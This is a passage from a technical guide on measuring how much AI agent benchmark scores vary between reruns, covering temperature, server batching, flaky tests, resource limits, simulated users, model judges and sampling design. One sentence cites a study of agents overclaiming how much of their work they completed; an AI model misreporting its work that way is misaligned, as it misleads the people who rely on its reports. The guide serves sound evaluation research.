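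| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The widest gap came at temperature zero, where Devstral-2 in nano-agent scored 60.6% in one run and 66.6% in another. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. For comparison, if a coin toss decided whether an agent passed each of the 500 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

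At temperature zero, the standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six pairs and rose in the other four. A standard deviation from only ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the rises may be due to chance, but the table provides no evidence that temperature zero reduces the spread.

Temperature did change how well DeepSWE-preview performed. In nano-agent it averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, and in R2E-Gym it lost 15 points. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. An evaluator who set the temperature to zero to stabilize the score would gain no stability and would measure a much weaker agent than the one its developers recommend. Devstral-2's averages barely changed, so the effect depends on the model.

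The researchers compared pairs of trajectories token by token to find where they diverged. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair diverged at token 5 of the output at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32. All four medians fall within the first 1% of the trajectory.

A median of 56 tokens before two runs diverge implies a chance of about 1.2% per token, and a median of 32 tokens implies about 2.1%. Khatri's experiment on batch sizes, in which a quarter of the bfloat16 texts had diverged by the 20th token, implies about 1.4%. The agents' runs therefore diverge about as early as we would expect from batch effects alone. At temperature zero, the typical pair also diverged during the model's first message, before any tool had replied, so the environment can't have caused that first difference.

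This early divergence probably explains why temperature zero didn't make the scores steadier. Temperature zero delayed the first difference between runs by only a few dozen tokens, in an attempt with dozens of tool calls. If the runs soon take different actions, as in the Django example, the first factor in the extended formula is close to 1 at either temperature. In that case, the spread depends almost entirely on how many tasks the agent passes only some of the time.

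Many tasks were passed in some attempts and failed in others. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so in five attempts it would both pass and fail about 37% of the tasks. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the share was 27%. The overall scores moved by only a point or two because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. The largest benefit from retrying came at temperature zero, where Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym gained 24.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5.

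The study covers one benchmark and three open-weight models. Bjarnason and colleagues used the standard deviations to calculate how many runs it takes to detect an improvement of a given size. They expect longer tasks to amplify variation further, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths. Mehta's results suggest that the choice of model may matter as much as task length.

### Tools, clocks and leftover state

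Even a batch-invariant server can't make two runs match if a tool's reply changes. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) makes the same point about deterministic decoding in general.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) gives a rough measure of how often command output changes between runs. The researchers needed exact copies of earlier agent runs, so they replayed 94 recorded trajectories. They could rebuild only 70, because the other 24 contained commands that printed different values each time. Most such values probably don't matter to the task, but any of them could change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

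Software engineers have long dealt with the same problem in flaky tests, which can pass or fail on unchanged code. Coding agents run tests and read the results, and many benchmarks use tests as graders, so a flaky test can affect both the agent's path and its final score. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) examined automatically generated tests of web services. The causes of flakiness it identified include timestamps, random identifiers, memory addresses in error messages and insufficient clean-up between tests. In two of the services, 1,081 tests were flaky because they checked for an error message as worded under one language setting. Such a test could pass every time on one machine and fail every time on another, so rerunning it on the same machine would not reveal the flakiness.

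Timing can cause subtler failures. *FlakyGuard* (2025), a tool that repairs flaky tests, fixed one that prepared a date and then called a function to check it. The function calculated its cut-off from the current time, so the test could fail if too much time passed between the two steps. In another case, tests running in parallel overwrote a shared setting.

*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) collected 86 flaky tests of complete web applications. Network trouble was the most common identifiable cause, accounting for 23 of the tests, although 15 of those came from two projects. The researchers could identify a cause for only 36 tests, even with the test code and the logs, so an evaluator who sees a task's result change between runs may never learn why. These figures are for ordinary software, and the proportions may be quite different for agents.

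Leftover state can bias a probe as well as add noise. If a database keeps the changes from one run, the next run starts from a different state, and the task may already be done. The attempts are then no longer independent, as Mehta notes about tools that share a database. Agreement between such runs could come from poor clean-up rather than a consistent agent.

### Memory and time limits

Evaluators usually run each attempt at a coding task in a container, an isolated environment with its own limits on memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how these limits affected scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The company had noticed that its results didn't match the public leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Its system killed any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources,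 even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts under the strictest setting to 0.5% with no limits, and the score rose by six points.

Fewer crashes explain only part of the rise in score. When Anthropic raised the limit to three times the recommended level, errors dropped to 2.1%, but the change in score was within the noise because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. When the limit was removed entirely, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost four. The extra memory let the model use approaches that were impossible before. In one task, which involved fitting a statistical model, some models began by installing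 a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container ran out of memory during the installation, before the agent had written any solution code.

Extra memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic changed the set-up on purpose, so the six-point difference measures reproducibility across set-ups and can't be used to estimate run-to-run variation. The study does show that a fixed set-up can also give different results. For example, under a strict memory limit, a brief surge in use may kill one attempt but not the next.

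Time limits can also change a result, since an attempt can fail because the model server or the network was slow. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly when it is busy, but they had not formally measured the effect. If they are right, five runs in one afternoon could agree more closely than five runs spread over a week.

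The Terminal-Bench maintainers later used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 of the benchmark. They gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. They also corrected 19 tasks that users or their own runs had shown to be flaky or badly specified. Under their versioning scheme, changing the agent's resources is a breaking change, so evaluators must then rerun the agents.

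### Simulated users

In some benchmarks, such as the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, a second language model plays a customer who talks to the agent. The customer's messages enter the agent's context, as tool replies do, and the agent's temperature setting doesn't control them. Rabanser and colleagues, who used τ-bench, set the agent's temperature to zero to rule out random sampling. Their examples of the remaining causes of variation are all numerical, such as batch size. Simulated customers may also have contributed, and so may web pages, because their other benchmark, GAIA, requires browsing.

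Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and used seven models in turn as the simulated user. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Some simulated users gave information too early. One opened the conversation with its name and phone number, so the agent had less to find out. Like the memory experiment, this study changed the set-up. Ordinary run-to-run variation also accounts for some of the range, because the agent attempted each task only once with each user model. All seven simulated users ran at temperature 1.0, so the agent would have faced a different conversation on each rerun even with the same user model.

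Random variation in one user model may matter much less than the choice of model. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents resist attacks, ran 1,575 trials at each of three temperatures for the simulated user. The pass rates were 71.6% at zero, 71.9% at 0.5 and 73.0% at 1.0, and the differences were not significant. However, the pass rate for one group of tasks changed by 15 points, and the overall averages don't show how many individual tasks switched between passing and failing.

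### Graders that are language models

A grader that is an ordinary program will usually give the same verdict on the same work. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* re-evaluated 46 results and found no disagreements. But even with a deterministic grader, the agent's work can still differ between runs. *AgentRewind* (2026) used 82 grading programs, none of which made a random choice or used the network, and ran every agent configuration three times. All three verdicts agreed in only 74.7% of cases.

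Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge when no program can check the work. The judge's output can vary at temperature zero for the same reasons as the agent's. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to pick the better answer in each of 29 pairs whose answers were similar in quality. At temperature zero, 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the model's most common verdict on the same pair. At temperature 1.0, the rates were 13.3% and 13.9%. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on one pair split evenly even at temperature zero. The order of the two answers changed at random between trials, so these were not exact reruns, and GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer whichever answer came first. Verdicts are also more likely to change when the two answers are close in quality.

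*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) repeated each verdict from four model judges ten times, with identical input and temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from real users, 0.13% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts flipped, compared with 4.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and as many as 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Gemini's flips largely averaged out, and the models at the top of its ranking stayed the same in all ten reruns. For the noisier Sonnet judges, the models in the top three or top five differed in about half of the comparisons between reruns.

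Both experiments involved short written answers. Agent trajectories are more complicated to judge, but in the available figures judges were no less consistent on them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran two judges three times each on 100 fixed trajectories, and the verdict changed on six trajectories with one judge and four with the other. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents exaggerate how much of their work they have done. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, assessed each of 774 runs eight times and gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of them.

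Whether the agent or the judge adds more noise depends on the benchmark. *AgentLens* (2026), which scores coding agents with both formal checks and a model's ratings, repeated one configuration five times. About 60% of the variance in the overall score came from the formal checks, because the agent finished some tasks in one run but not in another. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) tested models on 300 web-development tasks and found that the judge added more noise than the agent for one of them.

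An evaluator can separate variation in the judge from variation in the agent's run by grading the same saved trajectories several times, so that only the judge can vary. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, did this three times for two models and found standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three complete reruns, with a fresh agent, user and environment, gave 1.21 and 0.70. The second model's scores appeared to vary more when only the grading was repeated than when the whole process was. The two tests used different agent settings, and three runs are too few to measure either source of variation precisely.

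## Choosing the tasks, the number of runs and the settings to hold fixed

The choice of tasks and the number of runs per task determine whether sixty agent attempts can give a usable estimate of how well a score repeats or almost no information. It is best to make both choices before seeing any results, because it is tempting to stop as soon as two runs agree.

### Measuring the noise floor first

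Before running any agents, an evaluator can measure the noise floor by sending the model server the same request many times. This test uses no tools or environment, so any difference between the replies comes from the model or the server.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much replies vary when the same prompt is repeated. They used three clinical prompts, which asked the model to choose a treatment, name the most urgent action for a deteriorating patient, and read one laboratory value from a note. They sent each prompt 20 times to two small models on their own GPU, one request at a time, under three decoding settings. All 12 combinations of prompt, model and setting that used greedy decoding gave 20 identical replies. With random sampling, the two open-ended prompts gave 14 to 20 different replies, while the laboratory prompt gave one distinct reply with one model and three with the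 other.

They then repeated the test under load, sending each request with one to three others of varying length, so the batch changed from trial to trial. Four of the 12 greedy combinations now gave more than one reply. To check that the requests shared batches, the researchers timed four sent together, which took 8.3 seconds, compared with 21.9 seconds for four sent one after another. Without this check, identical replies might only mean that the server had queued the requests and processed them separately.

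Replies to the laboratory prompt never varied with greedy decoding, even under load. A prompt with only one sensible answer can therefore make a server look more consistent than it is. Contexts saved from early and late steps of real trajectories make better test prompts. The evaluator should compare the actions in the replies as well as the wording. In the clinical test, replies about the deteriorating patient differed in wording and in the type of shock they diagnosed, but all named the same action.

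Customers of a hosted service can't make the server idle, but they can send the requests at quiet and busy times of day and compare the results.

Twenty calls reliably detect only frequent variation. If a server gives an unusual reply to one request in 20, all 20 calls will match 36% of the time. Rarer differences still matter over a long attempt, because if two runs have a 1% chance of diverging at each step, about 40% of pairs of 50-step runs will diverge.

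The noise floor can change the rest of the design. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that greedy decoding on their idle GPU gave identical outputs each time. A probe at temperature zero would have found no variation, so they ran their agents at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7. If single requests never vary under realistic load but the agents' results do, the cause is more likely to be the tools, the environment or the grader.

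### Choosing the subset

A random sample of tasks is the simplest choice for estimating how much results vary across the whole benchmark. Every task is equally likely to be selected, so the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the average over all tasks. The evaluator should publish the list of selected tasks so that others can rerun them.

A small random sample can contain too many easy or hard tasks by chance. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the benchmark into groups, such as easy, medium and hard, and drawing a set number of tasks at random from each. If the groups are not sampled in proportion to their size, the evaluator has to weight the results:

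d = W₁d₁ + W₂d₂ + W₃d₃

where dₕ is the pairwise disagreement in group h and Wₕ is that group's share of the whole benchmark. Suppose that 60% of the tasks are easy, 25% medium and 15% hard, and that ten tasks from each group show disagreement of 4%, 30% and 10%. The simple average is about 15%, but the correct estimate for the benchmark is about 11%. With the right weights, an evaluator can spend more attempts on the medium group, where most of the variation is, without biasing the result.

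Taking the first tasks in the list is convenient and easy for others to copy, but it is as good as a random sample only if the order is unrelated to the content. Bellibatlu and colleagues took the first ten tasks from each of five families of 30, and they acknowledge that this would under-represent hard tasks if difficulty rises along the list. Including all five families mattered because repeatability differed sharply between two of them. When one model ran at temperature 0.7, its orders differed between runs on all ten tasks that required a service request, and on none of the ten that required recording an observation. If the list were grouped by family, its first 20 tasks could all have come from either one.

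Tasks of medium difficulty produce more flips per attempt, because p(1 − p) is greatest when the chance of passing, p, is 0.5. They suit an evaluator who wants to study why runs differ, or to test whether a change such as batch-invariant kernels makes them agree. But difficulty ratings can mislead, because they often come from the results of many models. If half of all models pass a task, each model might pass it half the time, in which case its result will flip between runs, or half the models might always pass and the others always fail, in which case it won't.

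The most misleading way to estimate how much results vary across the whole benchmark is to rerun only tasks whose results are already known to change between runs. Suppose an agent passes each of 20 tasks half the time and gets the same result every time on the benchmark's other 80. Two runs of the full benchmark will disagree on 10% of tasks on average, while two runs of only the 20 unstable tasks will disagree on 50%. Applying the 50% figure to the whole benchmark would predict a standard deviation of 5 points for the total score, when the true value is 2.2.

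Rerunning only the tasks whose results changed between earlier runs overstates how much the whole benchmark varies. Counting those earlier runs as well makes the overstatement worse, because every selected task changed in them by definition. The other tasks may also vary, since an agent that passes a task 90% of the time will often have passed it in every earlier run. To estimate the variation in the whole benchmark, the evaluator must sample from both groups and weight each group's results by the number of tasks in it.

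Selection can also bias the estimate downwards. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) describes a method for choosing a small, cheap set of coding tasks for comparing two versions of an agent. The tasks come from the DeepSWE benchmark, not to be confused with the similarly named model in the previous section. Conn repeatedly drew one of the four published runs for each agent on each task and calculated how strongly these single results correlated with the agents' scores on the full benchmark. Only 22 of the 113 tasks had a correlation of at least 0.5 in 95% of the draws. The method favours tasks whose single-run results are consistent, so rerunning only those tasks would probably underestimate the variation between runs on the full set.

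Conn also points out that a comparison needs headroom, because an agent that already passes every selected task cannot improve. A probe needs headroom too, because an agent that passes nearly every task will have a repeatable score whether or not its score on harder tasks would repeat.

### How many runs and how many tasks

If the agent has a chance p of passing a task each time, the chance that the task flips in m independent runs is

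1 − p^m − (1 − p)^m

The two subtracted terms are the chance that every run passes and the chance that every run fails.

| Chance of passing each attempt | 2 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 27% | 41% |

Three runs will give mixed results on most tasks that the agent passes about half the time. But a task that it passes 90% of the time will more often than not give the same result in all five of five runs. It would take 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing both a pass and a failure. The figures are the same for a task that the agent passes 10% of the time.

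The table also shows why evaluators shouldn't compare the share of flipped tasks between probes with different numbers of runs. The same agent will flip on more tasks in five runs than in two. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report pairwise disagreement, which does not rise with the number of runs.

A rerun on too few tasks can also miss flips. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks would flip in the planned number of runs. A random sample of 20 tasks has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of showing no flips. With 50 tasks, the chance is 8%.

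Even if a probe finds no flips, some of the benchmark's tasks may still flip. If a share θ of tasks would flip, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper bound on θ of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a probe of 20 tasks finds no flips, up to about 15% of the benchmark's tasks might still flip. Finding none in 50 tasks lowers this bound to about 6%.

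This bound applies only to flips in the same number of runs. If 20 tasks are each run twice and none flips, the agent could still have a one-in-ten chance of failing each of about four-fifths of the benchmark's tasks, since such a task flips in only 18% of pairs of runs. The bound also assumes that the tasks are a random sample and that their results are independent. If the tasks come in families whose results tend to vary together, as the clinical tasks did, 50 tasks provide less information than the formula implies.

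### Dividing 60 attempts

With a fixed budget, running each task more times means testing fewer tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) explains that tasks and runs are not interchangeable, because more tasks reduce uncertainty about performance across tasks, while more runs reduce uncertainty from variation between runs. Estimating within-task variance requires enough tasks to include some whose results vary, and enough runs of those tasks to observe the variation.

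Suppose an evaluator can run 60 attempts, and the agent passes half the time on a fifth of the tasks and gets the same result every time on the rest. The true within-task variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The standard error in the table below is the typical distance between a probe's estimate and this value.

| Design | Varying tasks expected in the sample | Standard error | Chance of seeing no flips |
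|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks × 2 runs | 6 | 0.027 | 4% |
| 20 tasks × 3 runs | 4 | 0.027 | 4% |
| 12 tasks × 5 runs | 2.4 | 0.031 | 8% |
| 6 tasks × 10 runs | 1.2 | 0.041 | 26% |

The first row is the easiest to check. With two runs, the usual unbiased estimate of a task's variance is 0.5 if the results differ and zero if they agree. The results for a randomly chosen task have a 10% chance of differing, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.15. Dividing by √30 gives 0.027.

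The first two designs are almost equally good, and concentrating the attempts on fewer tasks makes the estimate worse. None of the designs is precise, since even the smallest standard error is more than half the true value. Halving that error would take four times as many attempts.

The best design depends on how common unstable tasks are. If the agent passed every task half the time, the standard errors for the first three designs would be 0.046, 0.032 and 0.023, so more runs on fewer tasks would be better. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies can reasonably choose 20 tasks with three runs each, because that design does fairly well in both.

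Jarmak recommends first choosing the smallest difference that would change a decision, then estimating the variance from a small pilot and calculating how many tasks and runs are needed. The pilot can underestimate the variance, so Jarmak advises adding a margin.

Estimating the standard deviation of the total score directly, without using the results of individual tasks, takes many more runs. An estimate from three runs is uncertain by about 50%, and one from five runs by about 35%. Jarmak cites a recommendation from reinforcement learning research to use at least 20 runs in such a pilot. That many runs would be too expensive for most agent evaluations, so most probes have to rely on the task-by-task results.

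### What to hold fixed and record

To keep the set-up the same, the evaluator has to know what it is in more detail than most benchmark reports give.

| Part of the set-up | What to hold fixed and record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, number format, reasoning effort, output limit, temperature |
| Provider | Company or reseller, type of access, date and time of each attempt |
| Scaffold | Version, prompts, tools, step limit, rules for shortening long tool results |
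| Resources | Memory, processors, time limits, number of attempts running at once |
| Environment | Version of the starting state, method of resetting it |
| Grader | Version of the program, or the judge model with its prompt and settings |

A model's everyday name may not identify one version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page lists a dated snapshot, gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, as the default behind the short name. Anthropic describes claude-opus-5 as a fixed identifier, although it has no date. For an open model, the number format is part of the version. Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with 8-bit instead of 4-bit numbers. The model's orders still differed between runs on the ten tasks where they had differed before, but in another way. With 4-bit numbers, the model sent orders to different addresses in eight of the ten tasks, and in four it left out an order on some runs. With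 8-bit numbers, it used consistent addresses but left out orders in all ten.

Default settings can change with the model. According to Anthropic, a request that doesn't specify a thinking setting runs without thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic has also changed how many tokens each level of reasoning effort allows, so "high" on one version isn't the same setting as "high" on another. Developers can have another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, take over requests that Opus 5 refuses for cybersecurity reasons, in which case a security benchmark could score a mixture of two models.

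The provider matters because a reseller may not deliver the model it advertises. Dai and Fan tested a reseller that offered Claude, GPT and Grok models. They asked each model to count repeated letters in lists of up to 800 and compared its mistakes with those of the genuine model. All eight Claude names they tested made nearly the same mistakes, which meant one model was behind them all. The GPT and Grok names matched a single small OpenAI model. The operator later confirmed both findings. Rerunning tasks through this reseller might have shown excellent repeatability, but the results would have come from a different model than the one named.

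Small details of how the scaffold handles text can determine whether tasks succeed. An early version of Bellibatlu and colleagues' program merged the whole dialogue into a single prompt, and nearly every task failed because of formatting errors. Their final version cut long database replies to 6,000 characters, and they recorded each cut. Conn cites results from Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5.5's score by 5.1 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 2.8.

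Resource limits can change scores by several points, as Anthropic's experiments with memory showed, so they should stay the same throughout. The number of attempts running at once should be recorded with them, because attempts that share a machine compete for memory and can slow each other down.

The evaluator should also check that the environment resets. Over 1,000 runs, Bellibatlu and colleagues' agents issued 189 service requests, which the benchmark isn't supposed to carry out. The researchers checked the database afterwards and found none of them.

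The evaluator should also use the same grader for every run. Saving every trajectory lets the evaluator regrade the same work if the grader turns out to be faulty.

### Keeping the runs independent

All the calculations above assume that each run is a fresh attempt. A few common shortcuts break that assumption and make the agent look more consistent than it is.

Some scaffolds and gateways have a response cache, which stores the reply to each request and returns the copy when the same request comes again. This saves money during development, but in a probe the second run would receive the first run's opening reply, make the same tool call and probably continue along the same path. The evaluator should switch the response cache off. Identical response identifiers or replies that arrive almost instantly are signs that it is still on. Prompt caches on model servers are different, because the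 model still generates a new reply.

A shared random seed can also hide variation between runs. Above temperature zero, a server that uses the same seed for every run can make the same random choices each time. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe five such runs as "one draw repeated". Agreement among those runs would show that the seed works, but not how much the agent normally varies. The evaluator should either leave the seed unset or give each run a different one and record it. The same applies to environment seeds if the environment's randomness is part of what the benchmark is meant to test.

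When runs take place on different days, changes on the provider's side can add variation unrelated to the agent's ordinary randomness. Jarmak calls this temporal drift and advises evaluators to pin the model version, or to state that the provider doesn't allow this.

Pinning the model doesn't rule out changes elsewhere. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers, ignored one of its reasoning-effort settings for Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026, when it began to apply the setting. An evaluator who sent identical requests before and after that date could have tested the same model at two levels of effort.

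The simplest protection against changes over time is to complete all the runs within a short period and shuffle the order of the attempts. If the evaluator instead finishes run 1 before starting run 2, a slow hour on the server may affect only one of them. If the runs have to be spread over several days, doing at least two each day lets the evaluator separate differences between days from ordinary variation between runs. For example, if results differ on 8% of tasks between runs on the same day and on 15% between runs on different days, something may have changed between the days.

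Runs done within a short period all share the conditions of that period, so they don't show how the score changes over time. An evaluator who wants to know whether a score will come out the same next month should spread the runs out and describe the result as reproducibility over time instead of repeatability.

### Models without a temperature setting

Dai and Fan found no working temperature control on 33 of the 205 models they tested: 27 from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one from Google. Another 25 accepted a temperature but not a seed.

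Providers handle a request for temperature zero differently. Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 return an error. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to models, lists the same restriction for Claude Fable 5.1.

Developers can set a temperature only when a request's reasoning effort is "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support "none", and OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as rejecting it too, so evaluators apparently can't set a temperature on any of these four models. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but turning it off to fix the temperature would probably make the agent weaker. OpenAI also tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities when reasoning is on, so evaluators can't use them to find near-ties.

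Google's handling of temperature is the easiest to overlook because requests that set a custom value still succeed. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the value, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* describes the same behaviour for the later model. An evaluator could therefore mistakenly report that a run used temperature zero. In the migration checklist in *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google tells developers to remove the setting. Google plans to make future models return an error instead of ignoring it, according to the developer Schmalbach. The original Gemini 3 models did accept other temperatures, but Google Cloud strongly recommended staying at 1.0 because lower values could cause looping or worse performance.

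The reseller OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic's own service rejects it. Recording the provider therefore helps readers tell whether "temperature zero" had any effect. The noise-floor test can also help. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' experiment, 20 copies of an open-ended prompt gave at most three different replies under greedy decoding on a busy server, but at least 14 under random sampling. The test is less useful for long replies, which often diverge even at temperature zero.

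Dai and Fan also used their counting task to test whether models without a temperature setting are less repeatable. They first estimated, for each model, the list length beyond which it was wrong more often than right. They then repeated the test five times on ten models, using lengths around this limit. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a temperature, and they ran it at zero for comparison.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model run at temperature zero, varied the most. Its five new limits were 370, 424, 407, 370 and 370, and their standard deviation was 7.2% of its original limit, compared with 0.7% to 6% for the other nine models. Its individual answers were no more consistent than independent random draws with the same average accuracy. At the lengths that all five scans covered, its five answers were all right or all wrong 83% of the time, compared with an expected 87% for such draws.

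This evidence covers only one model at temperature zero, on a short counting task without tools. The ranking also depends on the lengths at which the scans start. When Dai and Fan started five scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash from much shorter lengths, its standard deviation rose from 2.2% to 12%, well above Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A fairer test would run the same model at temperature zero and at its default temperature. Even so, the result agrees with the SWE-bench reruns, in which temperature zero did not make scores steadier.

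A probe is still useful when the evaluator can't set the temperature. At the default setting, it can't separate the effects of random sampling from those of the server, but it measures the variation that users of the model will encounter. The evaluator should record whether the provider accepted the temperature, rejected it or ignored it, because a blank entry could mean any of the three.

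## Calculating run-to-run reproducibility from the results

A probe with N tasks and R runs gives N × R pass-or-fail results, which an evaluator can summarise in several ways. The invented grid from the first section, with five tasks and three runs, shows how much the summaries can differ. The model passed tasks A and B in every run, C in one run, D in two and E in none, and each run scored 60%.

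### Four measures of the same grid

The most familiar measure is the standard deviation of the run scores. If rⱼ is the score of run j and r̄ is the average score, it is

s = √[ Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)² / (R − 1) ]

The standard deviation, s, estimates how far a single run's score typically lies from the average of many runs. In the grid, s is zero. Some papers give the gap between the best and worst runs instead, which is harder to compare because it widens as runs are added. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected gap is about 1.1 standard deviations with two runs, 1.7 with three and 3.1 with ten.

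The flip rate is the share of tasks that both passed and failed at least once. If task i passed cᵢ times, it is

flip rate = (number of tasks with 0 < cᵢ < R) / N

Tasks C and D flipped, so the rate is 40%.

Pairwise disagreement is the chance that a randomly chosen task gives different results in two randomly chosen runs. Each task has R(R − 1)/2 pairs of runs, and the results differ in cᵢ(R − cᵢ) of them, so

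d = (1/N) Σᵢ 2cᵢ(R − cᵢ) / [R(R − 1)]

Tasks C and D each disagree in two of their three pairs and the other tasks in none, which gives d = 27%.

Within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's true chance of passing a task. The evaluator doesn't know p and has to use the observed share of passes, p̂ᵢ = cᵢ/R:

V = (1/N) Σᵢ [R/(R − 1)] × p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)

The factor R/(R − 1) corrects a bias: on average, p̂(1 − p̂) is lower than p(1 − p). Suppose an agent passes a task half the time, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. In two runs, the results will agree half the time, giving p̂(1 − p̂) = 0, and differ half the time, giving 0.25. The average is 0.125, half the true value, and with R = 2 the factor doubles it to 0.25. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives code for the same estimator under the name "prediction variance" and points out that adding tasks doesn't remove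 the bias, because it affects every task's estimate.

For the grid, V is 0.133. V is always half of d because the two formulas differ only by a factor of two. Disagreement is easier to explain, and variance is easier to use in further calculations.

The flip rate rises with the number of runs because another run can add tasks to the count but can't remove any. Pairwise disagreement doesn't, because every pair of runs has the same chance of disagreeing, 2p(1 − p), and extra runs only provide more pairs to average. The flip rate is still useful for finding tasks to inspect.

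### From task results to the spread of scores

A run's score is the average of N results. If the results of different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of that score is

SD = √(V/N)

For the grid, this is √(0.133/5), or about 16 points, although the three observed scores happened to be identical.

Three run scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation between runs. If the true value is 4 points, the estimate has a 22% chance of being below 2 points and an 11% chance of being above 6. The task results from the same three runs give a much better estimate. If the agent passes 16 of 50 tasks half the time and always gets the same result on the other 34, this estimate will typically be within about 0.3 points of the true value.

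The task results give a better estimate because each task provides a small measurement of the variation, and averaging these reduces the error. The three scores don't show which tasks changed, so gains and losses that cancel out don't appear in them. Wang compared the two methods in a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, where every result was a coin toss. The estimate from run scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from question results. Coin tosses favour the question-based estimate, and the ratio would be about 100 if only 20 of the 100 questions varied.

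The formula √(V/N) depends on the tasks being independent within a run. If the server is slow for an hour and many tasks time out, their results will fall together, and the score will vary more between runs than the formula predicts. Comparing s with √(V/N) can reveal this, because a value of s far above √(V/N) suggests that something affected whole runs. With only three runs, s would have to be about 1.7 times √(V/N) for chance to be an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

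### Seven configurations run twice

Su, Tian and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *ReFold* to apply these formulas to a real agent. They tested ways to shorten the history that a coding agent sends to its model at every step. To measure the noise, they ran each of seven configurations twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran Qwen3.6-27B at temperature zero on their own GPUs, with eight tasks at a time, and restarted the server before every run to empty its cache.

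The base configuration keeps the whole history. Mask hides all but the ten most recent tool results. Recall moves old results to a store from which the agent can fetch them. Compact replaces old history with a summary that the model writes. ReFold, the paper's own method, removes repeated text and shortens steps that the agent has marked as finished.

In the table, "lost" tasks passed only in the first run and "gained" tasks passed only in the second. The counts come from the paper, and the last four columns are calculated from them. The standard deviations are for a single run's score, in percentage points.

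| Configuration | Context limit (tokens) | Solved, run 1 | Solved, run 2 | Lost | Gained | Pairwise disagreement | Within-task variance | SD from the two scores | SD from task results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 16k | 38 | 35 | 5 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Recall | 16k | 27 | 24 | 7 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Mask | 16k | 17 | 25 | 5 | 13 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
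| Compact | 64k | 38 | 37 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
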